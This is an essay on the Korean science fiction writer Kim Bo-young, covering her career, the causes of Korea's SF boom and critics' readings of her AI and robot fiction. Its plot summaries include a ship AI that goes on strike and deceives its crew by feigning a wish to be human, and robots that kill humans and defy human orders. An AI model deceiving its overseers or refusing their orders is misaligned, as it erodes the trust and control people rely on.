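# Kim Bo-young in Korean public discussion of AI and the science fiction boom

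## Kim Bo-young and the rise of Korean science fiction

Kim Bo-young (born 1975) is a South Korean science fiction writer, many of whose stories centre on robots or artificial minds. She began publishing in the early 2000s, when the genre had few readers in Korea, and already had a reputation when the genre gained a mass readership in the second half of the 2010s. Korean critics interested in AI often turn to her 2017 novella "How Alike Are We", which is narrated by an AI in a human body. Publishers and journalists also present her as a forerunner of the younger writers who now top the bestseller lists. Her standing in discussions of AI rests partly on that description, for which the evidence is uneven.

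### Career and prizes

Kim came to fiction from the games industry. She worked as a developer, screenwriter and graphic designer at the now-defunct company Garam & Baram, according to the biography printed with Lim Taehun's *Interview with Kim Bo-Young* (2021). The interview appeared in *Korean Literature Now*, the magazine of the Literature Translation Institute of Korea (LTI Korea), a public body that promotes Korean writing abroad. Kim still earned money from games long after her first prize, and told Lim that she took consulting work in narrative design until 2016.

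KLWAVE's *Kim Bo-Young*, an author page run by LTI Korea, dates Kim's debut to 2004, when her novella "The Experience of Touch" won the first Korean Science and Technology Creative Writing Award. But in her essay *Korean SF is Always Korean* (2024), Kim says she published her first SF story in 2002. The dates probably differ because Korean literary biographies tend to count a writer's debut from their first prize.

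Kim advised the director Bong Joon-ho on the script of *Snowpiercer* (2013). Her story "An Evolutionary Myth" appeared in the American magazine *Clarkesworld* in 2015, and in 2019 HarperCollins bought the rights to three of her novels. Two of her books, *I'm Waiting for You* and *On the Origin of Species and Other Stories*, came out in English in 2021. The second was on that year's longlist for the US National Book Award for Translated Literature.

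Her Korean prizes are harder to follow, because English sources give similar names to different awards.

| Prize | Purpose | Other English names in use | Winners relevant here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Science and Technology Creative Writing Award | Launched new writers from 2004 | None in these sources | Kim Bo-young, 2004 |
| SF Award | Has honoured notable works since 2014 | South Korean SF Novel Award; South Korean Science Fiction Literature Award | Kim Bo-young, three times |
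| Korea Science Fiction Award | Has launched new writers since 2016 | Korean SF Award | Kim Cho-yeop, 2017 |

Sources also disagree on how many SF Awards Kim has won. The biography in Lim's interview lists three, while an author note in the American magazine Future Science Fiction Digest lists two. The bookseller Librairie Coréenne's page for her writing guide, *The Thoughts and Writings of Science Fiction Writers*, lists two grand prizes. The counts would agree if one of the three wins was not a grand prize, but none of these sources explains the difference.

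### Why the boom came when it did

Korean science fiction existed long before it became popular. Lee Ji-yong's study of what the genre has meant in Korea, *한국 SF의 장르적 특징과 의의* (2019), begins with a 1907 adaptation of Jules Verne. Lee argues that for some seventy years translators and writers used SF mainly to promote science and national modernisation, often in books for children. A readership that knew the genre's conventions formed only in the 1990s, in fan clubs on dial-up computer networks.

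The market stayed small for a long time after that. Kyobo, the largest bookshop chain, counted 30 original Korean SF titles in 2005 and 105 in 2019, according to Kwak Yeon-soo's *Acclaimed novelist bringing Korean sci-fi literature to the West* (2020). Sales grew faster. In The Korea Herald's *Technologically savvy Koreans latecomers to science fiction culture*, a Kyobo representative cited increases of 265.4% in 2018 and 134.4% in 2019. If both are year-on-year rises, Kyobo sold more than eight times as much science fiction in 2019 as in 2017. According to *Korean SF Now* (Yoo, 2024), science fiction entered the mainstream in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s and has developed steadily there since, while Korea went through a similar change within about a decade.

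The best-known book of the boom, *If We Cannot Go at the Speed of Light*, also came out in 2019. It was the first collection by Kim Cho-yeop, a biochemist by training who was then in her twenties. It has sold more than 400,000 copies in Korea, according to Leung's identically titled review in the *Korea Times* (June 2026).

Many Koreans trace the science fiction boom to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. On this explanation, the match convinced a broad public that the world of science fiction had already arrived. Byun (2017) wrote in *Korean Conceptions of The Future* that most people had believed, or wanted to believe, in the superiority of the human intellect, and that the result sobered them. The phrase "AlphaGo shock" refers to this reaction. In May 2016 the Seoul Digital Forum, a technology conference,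 used the match to introduce a session on science fiction, *SF, Tales of Another Us* (2016), with the novelist Bae Myung-hoon among the speakers.

In *한국 SF와 페미니즘의 동시대적 조우*, an article on Korean SF and feminism, Eunkyo Kang and Eunjoo Kim (2020) acknowledge that many people see the AlphaGo match as decisive, but argue that it cannot by itself explain why readers took to SF in the 2010s. Fast internet connections began to spread in the 1990s, and in the 2000s the country learned that the scientist Hwang Woo-suk had fabricated his stem cell research. Both made a deep impression on the public, but no SF boom followed either. Kang and Kim suggest another cause, the rapid spread of feminism in the second half of the 2010s.

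Kim Bo-young's account also supports this. Lim brought up the AlphaGo shock in a question, alongside the Sewol ferry disaster of 2014 and the revival of feminism from 2015. Kim did not pursue the topic of AlphaGo and talked instead about "Korean Gamergate", an episode that had led to her losing work.

In 2016 a voice actress in a video game tweeted a picture of a T-shirt that read "Girls Do Not Need A Prince". Male gamers turned on her and she lost her job. Gamers then demanded that companies remove the work of anyone they considered a feminist. Kim says they soon applied that label even to people who only objected to the removals. Illustrators suffered most. Many were women working part-time as subcontractors, without the protection of labour law. Some companies took down their pictures to calm the uproar, which encouraged further complaints, and the campaign spread to other creative industries.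 Game writing was Kim's main income at the time, and she had to stop everything she was working on.

"Paradoxically, 2016 was a breakout year for the Korean SF market," Kim told Lim. By her account, the affair made Korean publishers take a serious interest in feminism, and they soon noticed that most feminist utopias and dystopias were science fiction. Critics and readers took another look at Korea's existing SF writers. General readers who were new to the genre, most of them women, began reading it, and new writers followed.

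Kang and Kim give good evidence for the middle of this chain. They describe how, from 2015, Korean feminists took up older foreign novels such as Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, which resonated in a country that still had a law against abortion, and Gerd Brantenberg's *Egalia's Daughters*, from which the feminist website Megalia took its name. A new public learned to read science fiction through such books, and Korean anthologies of SF by women followed in 2018 and 2019. Yang's *Every Possible Thing Bar One* (2024) also connects recent Korean SF with the feminist revival of 2015.

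The first link is weaker. Kang and Kim date popular feminism from a series of events that includes a 2015 revolt on an online message board, the 2016 murder of a woman near Gangnam Station in Seoul and the 2018 MeToo movement, but not Gamergate. Hyo Jin Kim, in *Global Fandom Jamboree*, also names the Gangnam murder and MeToo. Gamergate looks like one episode in a larger movement, and Kim Bo-young may give it so much weight because she was working in the industry where it happened.

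Her date is also open to question. The critic Shim Wan-seon, in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Women are writing the resurgence of sci-fi in Korea* (2025), calls 2019 the watershed. According to Kyobo figures in the same article, men and women bought SF in equal numbers in 2010, women have been the majority only since 2020, and their share reached 68.2% in the first half of 2025. Kang and Kim date the first specialist SF publishers to around 2016, and the Korea Science Fiction Award began that year. So 2016 fits as the date when publishers turned to the genre, but the mass of readers arrived two or three years later. Work on some of the 2016 ventures presumably began before either AlphaGo or Gamergate.

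Park Sang Joon, head of the Seoul SF Archive, gives a longer history in *The Future Crossroads of Korean SF Literature* (2020). He lists the Hwang scandal, AlphaGo and the country's internet infrastructure as developments that pushed Koreans to think critically about technology. He adds the horror and fantasy bestsellers of the 1990s, the popularity of Tolkien and *Harry Potter*, and literary novelists who borrowed from SF. He sees Kim Cho-yeop's success in 2019 as the culmination of all these developments. Park treats the Hwang scandal as a cause, while Kang and Kim use it as a counterexample. Both can be right if such shocks add up over time, but Park's list omits feminism and doesn't explain why the new readers were mostly women.

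Jeon Sam-hye, then deputy president of the Science Fiction Writers Union, gave the *Korea Times* a simpler explanation for the genre's mostly female readership, which is that women, especially those in their twenties and thirties, read more books than men. If so, almost any kind of fiction that reaches the Korean mainstream will have mostly female readers, with or without a feminist movement. Jeon also thought that the genre's feminist and minority voices might have contributed. The sales figures cannot separate the two effects.

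Jeon's remarks come from Kwak's article *Science fiction's golden age in Korea?*, which almost certainly dates from spring 2020, although its web address suggests 2025. Kwak cites a 2019 reading survey as the latest available and expects the English edition of Bae Myung-hoon's *Tower*, which Yoo dates to 2020, "later this year". Kwak's profile of Bae, which has a similar web address, is dated 2 April 2020. The article's figure of about 52 union members, and the union's doubts about whether a golden age had begun, therefore describe an early stage of the boom.

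The gender balance has changed less among authors than among readers. Kim Hak-je, an editor at the SF publisher Hubble who organises the Korea Science Fiction Award, told Korea JoongAng Daily in July 2025 that about 47% (roughly 21) of the 44 authors who had debuted through it since 2016 were women. A single prize is a narrow sample, but the figure suggests that women have not taken over the genre as fully as is commonly thought. Women dominate the bestseller lists and the readership, while new writers are about evenly split between women and men.

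### Kim, Djuna and the younger writers

By her own dating, Kim had been publishing SF for fourteen years when the boom began, but whether younger writers learned from her is harder to establish. The strongest claim is in the author note in Future Science Fiction Digest, which credits her with having "immensely inspired" the younger generation but names no one she inspired. Librairie Coréenne's page calls her a writer's writer of SF and says that she embodies both the origins and the achievements of the Korean genre. An agency profile, *Kim Bo-young*, ranks her among Korea's most important SF authors. These are all promotional or introductory texts, in which such praise is routine.

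People with less commercial interest also rate her highly, but make more modest claims. The American critic Gary Wolfe calls her a leading SF writer in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews I'm Waiting for You and Other Stories* (2021), which is a judgement of her rank and not of whether she has followers. Choi Ji-in, an editor at the genre publisher Rabbithole Books, told Korea JoongAng Daily that five writers had laid the foundation for the boom: Kim (spelled "Kim Bo-yong" in the paper), Djuna, Bae Myung-hoon, Chung Se-rang and Jeong So-yeon.

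Kim's part in opening the English-language market is better documented. Kwak credits her with having "paved the way" there and reports that she was the first Korean SF writer to sell novels to a major American publisher. The 2015 *Clarkesworld* story and the 2019 HarperCollins deal support this. In 2020, Park also singled out her progress abroad. These successes set a commercial precedent, but they do not show what other writers took from her fiction.

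Scholars who look for a founder usually choose Djuna, a pseudonymous writer who began posting stories online in 1994, eight years before Kim's first. Lee Ji-yong, who makes the most detailed case, argues that earlier Korean writers had either used SF to teach science or tied it to nationalist themes. Djuna knew the genre's conventions thoroughly and used them in stories set in recognisable Korean places, without the nationalism. In the novel *Daerijeon* ("Proxy War"), alien tourists fight in Bucheon, a nondescript satellite city of Seoul. Lee concludes that Korean SF acquired a character of its own only with Djuna. In the same history, Lee describes the prize that launched Kim's career as one of the ways a later group of writers entered the field.

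Seoyeon Lee (2022), in *Science Fiction and Feminism in South Korea*, goes further and attributes the new generation of feminist SF partly to Djuna's influence. She quotes none of the younger writers on what they owe to Djuna, so this claim too rests on a critic's reading. She discusses Kim Cho-yeop, Yun I-hyeong and others but never mentions Kim Bo-young, a striking omission given how closely Korean critics connect "How Alike Are We" with feminism. Kang and Kim see less of a contest between Djuna and Kim Bo-young. They call Djuna's standing in the field unrivalled, but they devote half of their article to Kim Bo-young and say no account of Korean SF can leave out either writer. They place Kim Cho-yeop among the newer names now widening the field.

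In *Interview with Kim Choyeop* (2020), the novelist Bora Chung asked Kim Cho-yeop about her favourite writers, and she said she liked the fiction of Jeong So-yeon and Kim Bo-young. When Chung later asked which works had helped her grow as a writer, she named three American novelists, Octavia Butler, Elizabeth Moon and Nancy Kress, and did not mention Kim Bo-young. Reading the three Americans around the time of her debut, she was surprised at how deeply SF could go into its characters' inner lives, and she wondered whether her own interest in inner conflict came from them.

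Kim Bo-young has insisted on this distinction between liking a work and being influenced by it. An American magazine once asked her to write about the works that had influenced her. She offered a list of books she liked instead, since her translator thought American readers would not know the Korean comics that had actually formed her. By Kim's account, the editors removed her explanation and presented the list, which included Octavia Butler, as her influences. A Taiwanese publisher then described her on a book cover as an author influenced by Butler, and an Italian interviewer repeated the claim. Kim objected that Butler's work had reached Korea only in 2011, nine years after her own first SF story. The current version of the essay, *Bo-Young Kim on Finding Unlikely Sci-Fi Influences*, does include a sentence separating her favourites from her formative reading. By the same standard, Kim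 Cho-yeop's remark shows only that the most successful writer of the boom admires Kim Bo-young.

Kim has had other ways to reach younger writers. According to the biography attached to her essay, she regularly lectures, sits on prize juries and edits SF anthologies, and her writing guide draws on the contest entries she has read. A juror and editor can shape a field even if no one lists her books among their favourites. But these biographical notes come with no account from a writer she taught, selected or edited, so they show only that she had the opportunity to influence younger writers.

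Kim Bo-young's work also sold well during the boom. On a 2022 list of SF sales that Yang cites, twenty years after her first story, she ranked sixth overall and third among Korean authors. Kim Cho-yeop held first and third place, Cheon Seon-ran held second, and foreign authors took fourth and fifth.

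## What she has said about artificial intelligence

Kim talked about AI at some length in an October 2021 interview with Lim Taehun, a literary critic at Chosun University who studies literature and technology. This was more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and AlphaGo was the only real AI system that came up. The interview was about her fiction, but Lim gave her several openings to talk about the technology. He mentioned the AlphaGo shock when he asked about the writing of "How Alike Are We", and later asked her outright, "What is artificial intelligence to you?"

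Kim said that she draws her AI characters from her understanding of a family member, and that she finds it easy and fun to imagine an AI's personality. She gave no opinion on what real AI systems can do, who should control them or whether they are dangerous. She did argue that an artificial mind would fail to notice something people see at once, and she denied that her fictional AIs are good. Both claims are hard to judge without knowing the plot of the novella.

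### The plot of "How Alike Are We"

The novella came out in 2017 in a Korean anthology of stories set in the solar system. *Clarkesworld* published an English translation by Jihyun Park and Gord Sellar in October 2019. A year later, Arzak released a Korean book with the same title, which LTI Korea's KLWAVE catalogue lists as *How similar are they?*.

The supply ship *Hyeja* is heading for Jupiter's moon Europa when it receives a distress call from Saturn's moon Titan and diverts to deliver relief supplies. The crew fall out with one another. Then the ship's crisis-management AI, HUN-1029 or "Hun", goes on strike, demanding to be transferred into a humanlike body kept on board and treated the same as the human crew. Hun narrates from inside that body. It lost much of its memory in the transfer and no longer knows why it asked for this.

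Kang and Kim give the fullest summary of the plot, which they say takes the form of a detective story. Hun says, "There's something I can't see" (a line that heads Personal Anthology's *‘How Alike Are We’ by Kim Bo-Young*), and studies the crew to find out what it is. The navigator opposes every plan the captain makes for supplying Titan, although the ship has almost arrived. The pilot and the communications officer back the navigator, and only the programmer helps the captain. The navigator's group beat Hun, lock it up and try to rape it. The captain also threatens Hun at first, but then works with it to complete the mission.

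Hun turns out to have followed its manual. The manual's theory was that a humanlike intruder would reunite the crew by giving them a common enemy. But the captain sided with the intruder, and the others grew more hostile. Just before they mutiny, Hun asks whether the captain did something wrong before the voyage. The captain answers that plenty of men won't listen to a woman.

Hun cannot see sexism because a South Korean official who believed it did not exist deleted the information about it. Hun picked a crew with a common nationality and language but ignored the balance of men and women. The captain and the programmer are the only women among the main characters. Even the captain eventually gives up on the delivery as too dangerous and unlikely to help, but Hun insists on it. It leaves its borrowed body in the captain's arms and takes the landing craft down to Titan.

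Kim told Lim that Korean is not inflected for gender, so a writer can delay revealing a character's gender or leave it open. She was talking about translation in general, but the novella depends on this. Kang and Kim think readers will easily take the captain and the programmer for men. The surprise can also work in English. The reviewer in Quick Sip Reviews' *Quick Sips* (2019) thought readers would notice the sexism on board but, sharing Hun's ignorance, still expected the missing thing to be physical, perhaps an alien or a piece of technology.

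### How she wrote it

Many science fiction stories are about a human mind in a mechanical body. Kim set out to write the reverse, an AI in a human body, but got stuck on the question "Why did this AI want to become human?" Perhaps it wanted to do things that are easy for people and impossible for machines. She could not settle on an answer and put the story aside for a long time.

The solution came to her while she was watching *The Masked Singer*, a television contest in which viewers guess who is singing behind a mask. It struck her that people rely on stereotypes to tell whether a singer is a man or a woman, and that an AI would find this hard. Kim doesn't explain how this answered her original question, but the answer is in the plot. Hun took a body as a last resort, not because it ever wanted to be human. Its normal methods of crisis management had failed because it could not see what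 was dividing the crew.

The story was almost due when Korean Gamergate broke out, and her draft now seemed too superficial to publish. She revised it hurriedly and sent it to her editor chapter by chapter. In the new version she drew on her bafflement at the "hate and madness that can suddenly spread in a restricted environment", which may be why the mutiny on the sealed ship matters so much.

AlphaGo plays no part in this account, and nothing Kim says suggests that it inspired the novella. She gives no date for her first idea, but it probably came before the match in March 2016, because by the time Gamergate began later that year she had already set the story aside for a long time, returned to it and promised it to the anthology. Readers in 2017 may well have had AlphaGo in mind, as Lim's question implies.

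### Why an AI might not see gender

Kim argues that people can tell a stranger's gender instantly because they hold countless stereotypes, for example that a short person is a woman or that a deep voice belongs to a man. Someone who did not stereotype would find this difficult. AIs, she says, do not reproduce sexually, so they have no gender and therefore "no reason to distinguish between genders". She calls it "a logical conclusion" that an AI would struggle to tell people's gender. She adds that people immediately assign a gender even to an AI that says it has none.

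The argument is weak where it infers that an AI with no gender has no reason to notice gender. An ornithologist has good reason to tell male birds from female ones without being a bird. Whether an AI has such a reason depends on its task. Hun has an excellent one, because Hun's task is to keep a human crew working together, and the voyage goes wrong largely because Hun cannot see how gender affects them.

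The deletion is another difficulty for the idea that AIs are blind to gender by nature, because the official would then have had nothing to delete. Heo Yoon (2021), in *‘일할 수 없는 몸’을 전유하는 페미니스트 SF의 상상력*, an article on Kim Bo-young's fiction and the idea of the body that cannot work, quotes Hun's explanation that an official had erased the data in the belief that "no such thing exists". Kang and Kim describe what was lost as knowledge of sexism, while Heo describes it as everything about the differences between men and women. On either account, Hun would have had the information it needed if the official had not deleted it.

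Kim's argument fits the plot better if we distinguish sorting people by gender from knowing that people do it. Hun has no inclination to sort people, so once the official has removed the knowledge, nothing in Hun's own existence would lead it back to that knowledge. Even after learning the truth, Hun sees no merit in the practice. According to Heo, Hun calls understanding people by their gender "data contamination". When the captain kisses it, Hun wonders for the first time what sex it is, but still doesn't think the question is important.

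Kim's other claim, that people assign a gender to machines, has better support. The novella hints that Hun's body is female in form, and Kang and Kim think this is partly why the captain identifies with it. Outside fiction, Siyeon Lee observes in *Will the Artificial Mind Have No Gender?* that digital assistants such as Siri and Cortana have been mostly female or female by default. They repeat the stereotype of the secretary, and users routinely subject them to verbal sexual abuse. In these cases the manufacturer chose a gender before users could.

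### Machines that learn from people

Even without a sex of its own, an AI can learn from data to sort people by sex, a distinction Kim thinks it has no reason to make. In *데이터화 사회에 여성은 존재하는가?*, the media scholar Lee Hee-eun (2021) argues that automated systems tend to preserve or amplify existing discrimination, however neutral they look. Amazon introduced an AI hiring system in the name of fairness, then scrapped it because it was biased against female applicants. Lee Hee-eun also cites research which found that software that classifies people as male or female from images can reinforce stereotypes.

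Lee Hee-eun says AI systems get their categories from people, who collect the data, label it and correct the results. A program recognises cats, for example, because people have marked the cats in thousands of pictures. That description is dated, since large language models now learn mainly from unlabelled text. But people wrote most of that text, and it is full of gender stereotypes, along with a vast amount of writing about sexism. Given a log of events on the *Hyeja*, a current chatbot would probably soon suspect that sexism was the cause. Hun is so ignorant only because someone has tampered with its data.

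Lee Hee-eun also describes a failure much closer to Hun's. The writer Caroline Criado Perez has argued that there is far less data about women than about men, so men become the standard for everyone. Car makers, for example, have usually run crash tests with a dummy modelled on a 70-kilogram man, and the resulting safety equipment suits men of that build. An AI trained on such data will have little information about women's bodies, women's work or violence against women. Criado Perez thinks most of these gaps are not deliberate, whereas the official in the novella created one on purpose.

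The novella bears most directly on real AI through Hun's judgement, which shows how removing gender from a system to make it fair can leave the system unable to recognise unfairness. Hun had reported that the captain was oversensitive, wary and distrustful of the crew, and had counted this against her fitness to command. As Heo points out, she was protecting herself from men who threatened her. Hun had no prejudice against women, but it still penalised her for how men treated her. Quick Sip Reviews compares Hun's position to managing a black captain and a nearly all-white crew as if racism did not exist.

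Lee Hee-eun doubts that better data alone would solve the problem. When face recognition failed on darker faces, one remedy was to collect more varied images. According to Lee Hee-eun, this led to images of women's faces being collected illegally and violently in Zimbabwe to sell to American technology companies. The novella is similarly pessimistic about technical fixes, as Hun learns the truth just before the mutiny and it happens anyway.

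The best defence of Kim is that "How Alike Are We" is a thought experiment about human perception, not a forecast. She got the idea from watching people guess at singers behind masks. Hun is an observer who lacks one category, and its confusion makes readers notice how constantly they use that category. This works whether or not anyone ever builds such a machine.

The defence works for the novella but not for everything Kim said in the interview, where she applied her conclusion to AIs in general. That broader claim is wrong about systems that learn from human data, including the chatbots most people now mean by AI.

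### Logical, not ethical

In Kim's "How Alike Are We", and in her "On My Way to You", a story in letters about a couple trying to reunite across space for their wedding, an AI resolves a human catastrophe. Lim said that both AIs reason by strict logic and yet take the side of good. Kim disagreed. "I don't think the AIs I portray are ethical," she said. "They are simply logical in a way that humans aren't." She added that this sometimes looks like ethics to humans. She writes these characters as not judging, whereas most people judge even when they say they don't.

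Much of Hun's behaviour supports her view. It is following a manual when it makes itself the target of the crew's hatred, though this looks like self-sacrifice. It also misleads the people it is supposed to help by pretending that it wants to be human, which a more scrupulous agent might have hesitated to do.

Hun's remarks on the self, from which the novella takes its title, show how logic can pass for ethics. People decide whether someone else has a self, Hun says, by asking how alike that other is to them, and this is no more than habit. It points out that people have often refused to count slaves, colonised peoples and other races as human. Hun is pointing out an inconsistency, but a reader will hear a moral criticism. (Its supporting claim that humans and insects share 99% of their genetic information is false.)

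Logic explains the ending less well. Hun can use it to work out how to get supplies to Titan, but not to decide that the people there are worth the trouble. That aim comes from the rescue mission, and with a different aim Hun might have used the same reasoning and left them to die. Heo also reports that Hun feels relief and satisfaction at being able to make the delivery, which sounds like more than calculation. Lim was right to see something good in what Hun does, although much of that good comes from the mission people gave Hun.

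### "Scripter"

Lim also asked about "Scripter", a story from 2008, and called it a kind of Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine's ability to think could be judged by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. In Kim's story, as Hallett summarises it in *On the Origin of Species and Other Stories by Bo-Young Kim*, a character called the Traveller enters an obsolete virtual reality game to persuade its last human player to leave before the game shuts down for good. But the player he finds, the Hunter, may be one of the game's own programmed characters, and the Hunter suspects the same of him. Soon each also doubts his own humanity. Unlike the judge in Turing's test, the Traveller does not know that he is human, and if he is a program, he may disappear with the game.

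Kim told Lim that "Scripter" reflected her experience as a game developer. She said that a game script guides players much as a docent guides visitors, and that where developers place rewards determines whether players fight or cooperate. Developers could in principle build a utopia this way, she said, but chief executives and investors want to make money, and that gets in the way. Her remarks draw on years of professional experience, but they are about human players and game companies rather than artificial minds.

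## How Korean critics read her robots and AI characters

Korean scholars were slow to study Kim Bo-young's fiction. In 2021 Heo found little criticism of it, because academic work on Korean SF had only recently picked up. Lee So-yeon (2024), in *노출된 몸과 소멸하는 자아* ("Exposed Bodies and Dissolving Egos"), listed seventeen studies of Kim Cho-yeop, one of which also covers Kim Bo-young, and five more on Kim Bo-young. Much of this work is about the "posthuman", a word Korean critics use for beings or outlooks that no longer treat the human as the fixed centre or measure of value. Kim Bo-young's AI narrator and her planet of robots suit this theme, but the critics mostly use them to examine how people treat one another.

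### Sexism through the eyes of an AI

Kang and Kim thought earlier critics of Korean SF about gender had surveyed the stories without relating them to the feminist movement of the time. They wanted to read such fiction as contributing to feminist thought as well as reflecting it. They chose two novellas from the same 2017 anthology, "How Alike Are We" and Djuna's "The Second Nanny".

Kang and Kim's reading of Kim Bo-young's novella starts from defamiliarisation, the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky's idea that art can make people see a familiar thing as if for the first time. The theorist Darko Suvin later defined science fiction in these terms, as fiction that adds something new to its world and, through the contrast, makes readers look critically at their own. Many American feminist SF writers of the 1970s imagined futures without sexism. Kang and Kim point out that Kim Bo-young instead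 kept the sexism and had an AI that knew nothing about it describe what happened. They see the *Hyeja* as another version of Korea. The official who deleted Hun's data reminds them of the interior ministry, which in 2016 published a "birth map" showing the number of women of childbearing age around the country.

Once readers learn the truth, they have to ask why they assumed the captain was a man. Kang and Kim compare this to what many Korean women described after the 2016 murder near Gangnam Station, when everything they thought they knew about the world seemed to rearrange itself.

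Kang and Kim also consider Hun as a character in its own right. They argue that the captain sides with Hun because she is an outsider herself. Sympathy between women and monsters or aliens is an old cliché of feminist SF, which they explain with an idea from the philosopher Luce Irigaray. If men are the standard, a woman and an android belong together because neither is a man. Kang and Kim think the novella goes beyond this. The captain realises that in identifying with Hun she had failed to see it for what it was, and she apologises. Hun learns about human life by having a body, and each comes to accept that the other is different.

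On its way down to Titan, Hun calls the people there "those who resemble me". Kang and Kim take this resemblance, too, as an acceptance of difference. They conclude that sexism and prejudice against other species follow the same logic, and that nobody can escape it without first recognising gender.

Their account of defamiliarisation is convincing because it explains how the plot affects a reader, but I find their reading of Hun's last phrase less convincing because it makes "resemble" mean nearly its opposite. Perhaps Hun, after its time in a body, feels that it has something in common with people, and so has picked up the habit it criticised in them.

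### Bodies that cannot work

Heo is more interested in who counts as a citizen. At first only people with property had full citizenship. Later, wage earners gained it too, which made willingness to work a civic duty and excluded those who could not work. Disability was also understood in terms of work. An early nineteenth-century American pension law for veterans of the War of Independence defined it as being unable to do productive work, so blindness or a lost leg did not in itself count as a disability.

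Robots belong in this history because their inventor, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, conceived them as workers. He took the word from *robota*, forced labour, and a full Korean translation of his play *R.U.R.* appeared in 1925. Korean newspapers of the 1920s marvelled at artificial people who would never rest or complain. Heo opens the article with a recent story by Yoon I-hyeong in which a childcare robot sees a grandmother looking after a child without a break and mistakes her for another robot.

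Heo finds that the able and the disabled have changed places in several of Kim's early stories. In "The Fifth Sense" (2002), everyone uses sign language, and the police hunt people who can hear. Signers cannot talk while they carry things, but no one regards that as a disability. In "Superior Genes" (2006), the ten thousand inhabitants of Skydome, bred for health and beauty, live for 200 years, supported by taxes from the sixty million people of Kiva. An idealist from Skydome offers Kiva the use of a gene-screening machine. The village head, whose granddaughter is hard of hearing, is not interested, and explains that Skydome's people are the helpless ones. They need enormous meals, constant temperatures and every vaccine, and could not survive a day without Kiva's care.

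Heo reads gender as a disability in "How Alike Are We". The captain is capable, but the men's hostility prevents her from doing her job properly. Heo relates Hun's misjudgement of her to the work of Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway, feminist theorists of science who argued that so-called objective knowledge often reflects the viewpoint of the powerful. Hun's knowledge reflects the viewpoint of the official who censored its data.

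Heo argues that institutions decide who is unable to work, sometimes regardless of what a person can do. In this sense the captain is disabled, even though the trouble lies with her crew. The article closes with the real case of Byun Hui-su, a South Korean staff sergeant. After she underwent a gender transition, the army classified her as disabled and discharged her, although she was physically fit to serve. She died in March 2021, before the court hearing on her discharge.

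### The "On the Origin of Species" stories

Kim carries this kind of reversal furthest in three linked stories about a robot civilisation. The first appeared in 2005 and the third in 2023, when the Korean book 종의 기원담 came out. The 2021 English collection contains only the first two. Shelf Awareness' *On the Origin of Species and Other Stories* (2021) calls them the most fascinating part of the collection.

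In the stories, pollution has blocked out the sun and left the Earth too cold and dry for organic life. Only robots remain, and they have cities, universities and religions. By their definition, which Heo quotes, a living thing must have a will of its own, run on electricity, contain a chip and be made in a factory. They claim to have abolished "modelism", or prejudice against certain models, but it persists. Robots of the 2000 series rarely get a higher education, partly because their faces show what they feel. The main character, Kay, belongs to the 1029 series, a number that Kim later reused for Hun. The 1029s have soft faces that crack in the open air, and many pay for gold plating to look like the 700s.

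At university Kay comes across the idea that organic matter might be alive. Kay resists it at first, but then helps found a new science, organic biology. The researchers discover that organisms need water and oxygen, both of which corrode robots. They get a seed to sprout. Their bodies rust in the damp laboratory air, but they are too elated to stop.

Kay leaves, and the others create human beings. When Kay visits thirty years later, the robots are worshipping the humans and sacrificing themselves for them. Kay feels the attraction too, and every robot looks like a poor copy next to the humans. Kay decides that the humans will bring about the end of the robots and kills them, although the one colleague who had always understood Kay tries to prevent it.

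But some humans survive. By the third story, robot society is hunting down those who worship humans, while slime moulds and lichens spread across the Earth by themselves. Kay now runs the environment agency. A human called Sia proposes that the two species live side by side. Kay refuses, saying this is impossible as long as humans can give orders that robots cannot resist.

But defying a human goes against Kay's wiring, and the strain burns out the circuit that made humans seem sacred. Kay no longer reveres or hates them, and sees them as ordinary creatures struggling to survive. When the agency's staff arrive to wipe them out, the humans win Kay over by giving one last, irrevocable order that robots no longer have to obey them.

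### Robots as stand-ins for people

Heo, who wrote before the third story appeared, treats the robots as an allegory of human beings. Kay belongs to a minority, the models with four-digit numbers, which resemble humans most closely and which other robots consider the least intelligent. These models joke, hint and leave things unsaid, so employers think them too emotional for research or administration. Heo thinks Kay's killing of the humans raises the question of whether people can live with others despite their own vulnerability.

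The allegory works well for the prejudice among robots, but less well once the humans arrive. Employers may reject a person for showing too much feeling, but no group of people is born with an instinct to worship another.

Heo also says that in these stories the history of robots comes before the history of humans, but that is true only of the humans made in the laboratory. In a 2021 review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, the Seoul-based essayist Colin Marshall describes an earlier human civilisation whose factories ruined the climate, and says that the robots have re-created their creator. Lee So-yeon also assumes that humans once built the robots. In Heo's version the robots make their own god, which takes the mystery out of creation, but if humans came first, the robots bring back a former master whose authority is still built into them. The third story supports this second reading,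 since it includes orders that no robot can refuse.

Marshall, by comparison, writes for foreign readers and does without the theory. In his 2021 review, he at first pictured the robots as something like Johnny 5, the friendly machine in the film *Short Circuit*. He enjoyed the stories as satire, especially of present-day South Korea, and singled out the cosmetic surgery and the unequal access to education. In *What Has Passed and What Is to Come*, Marshall (2023) wrote that the robot novella "looks past the specifics of the nation" to the existence of humanity. He observed that most science fiction is about where humans are going, but that in this novella that question is inseparable from where they came from. The two reviews are compatible because most of the satire is in the setting and the larger question is in the plot. Like Heo, Marshall finds human prejudice in the robots' ranking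 of models, but he never mentions disability.

### Living with what harms you

Lee So-yeon asks how Korean SF imagines surviving ecological disaster. She looks at works that end with the survivors accepting the damage and becoming something different, whereas most disaster stories, in her account, end in rescue or extinction. Besides 종의 기원담, she discusses two works by Kim Cho-yeop, the novel 파견자들 ("Dispatchers", 2023) and the short story "오래된 협약" ("The Old Pact").

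In 파견자들, alien organisms have contaminated the Earth's surface, and people have retreated underground. They believe infection destroys the self and is therefore a kind of death. But Taerin, the main character, has shared her body since childhood with a voice called Ssol, which turns out to be one of the organisms. On the surface, she meets people in a swamp who have merged with the organisms and accept their new life. In the end, the two sides establish a border zone. The organisms there learn not to invade human selves, and the humans live permanently infected, joined to a planet-wide network.

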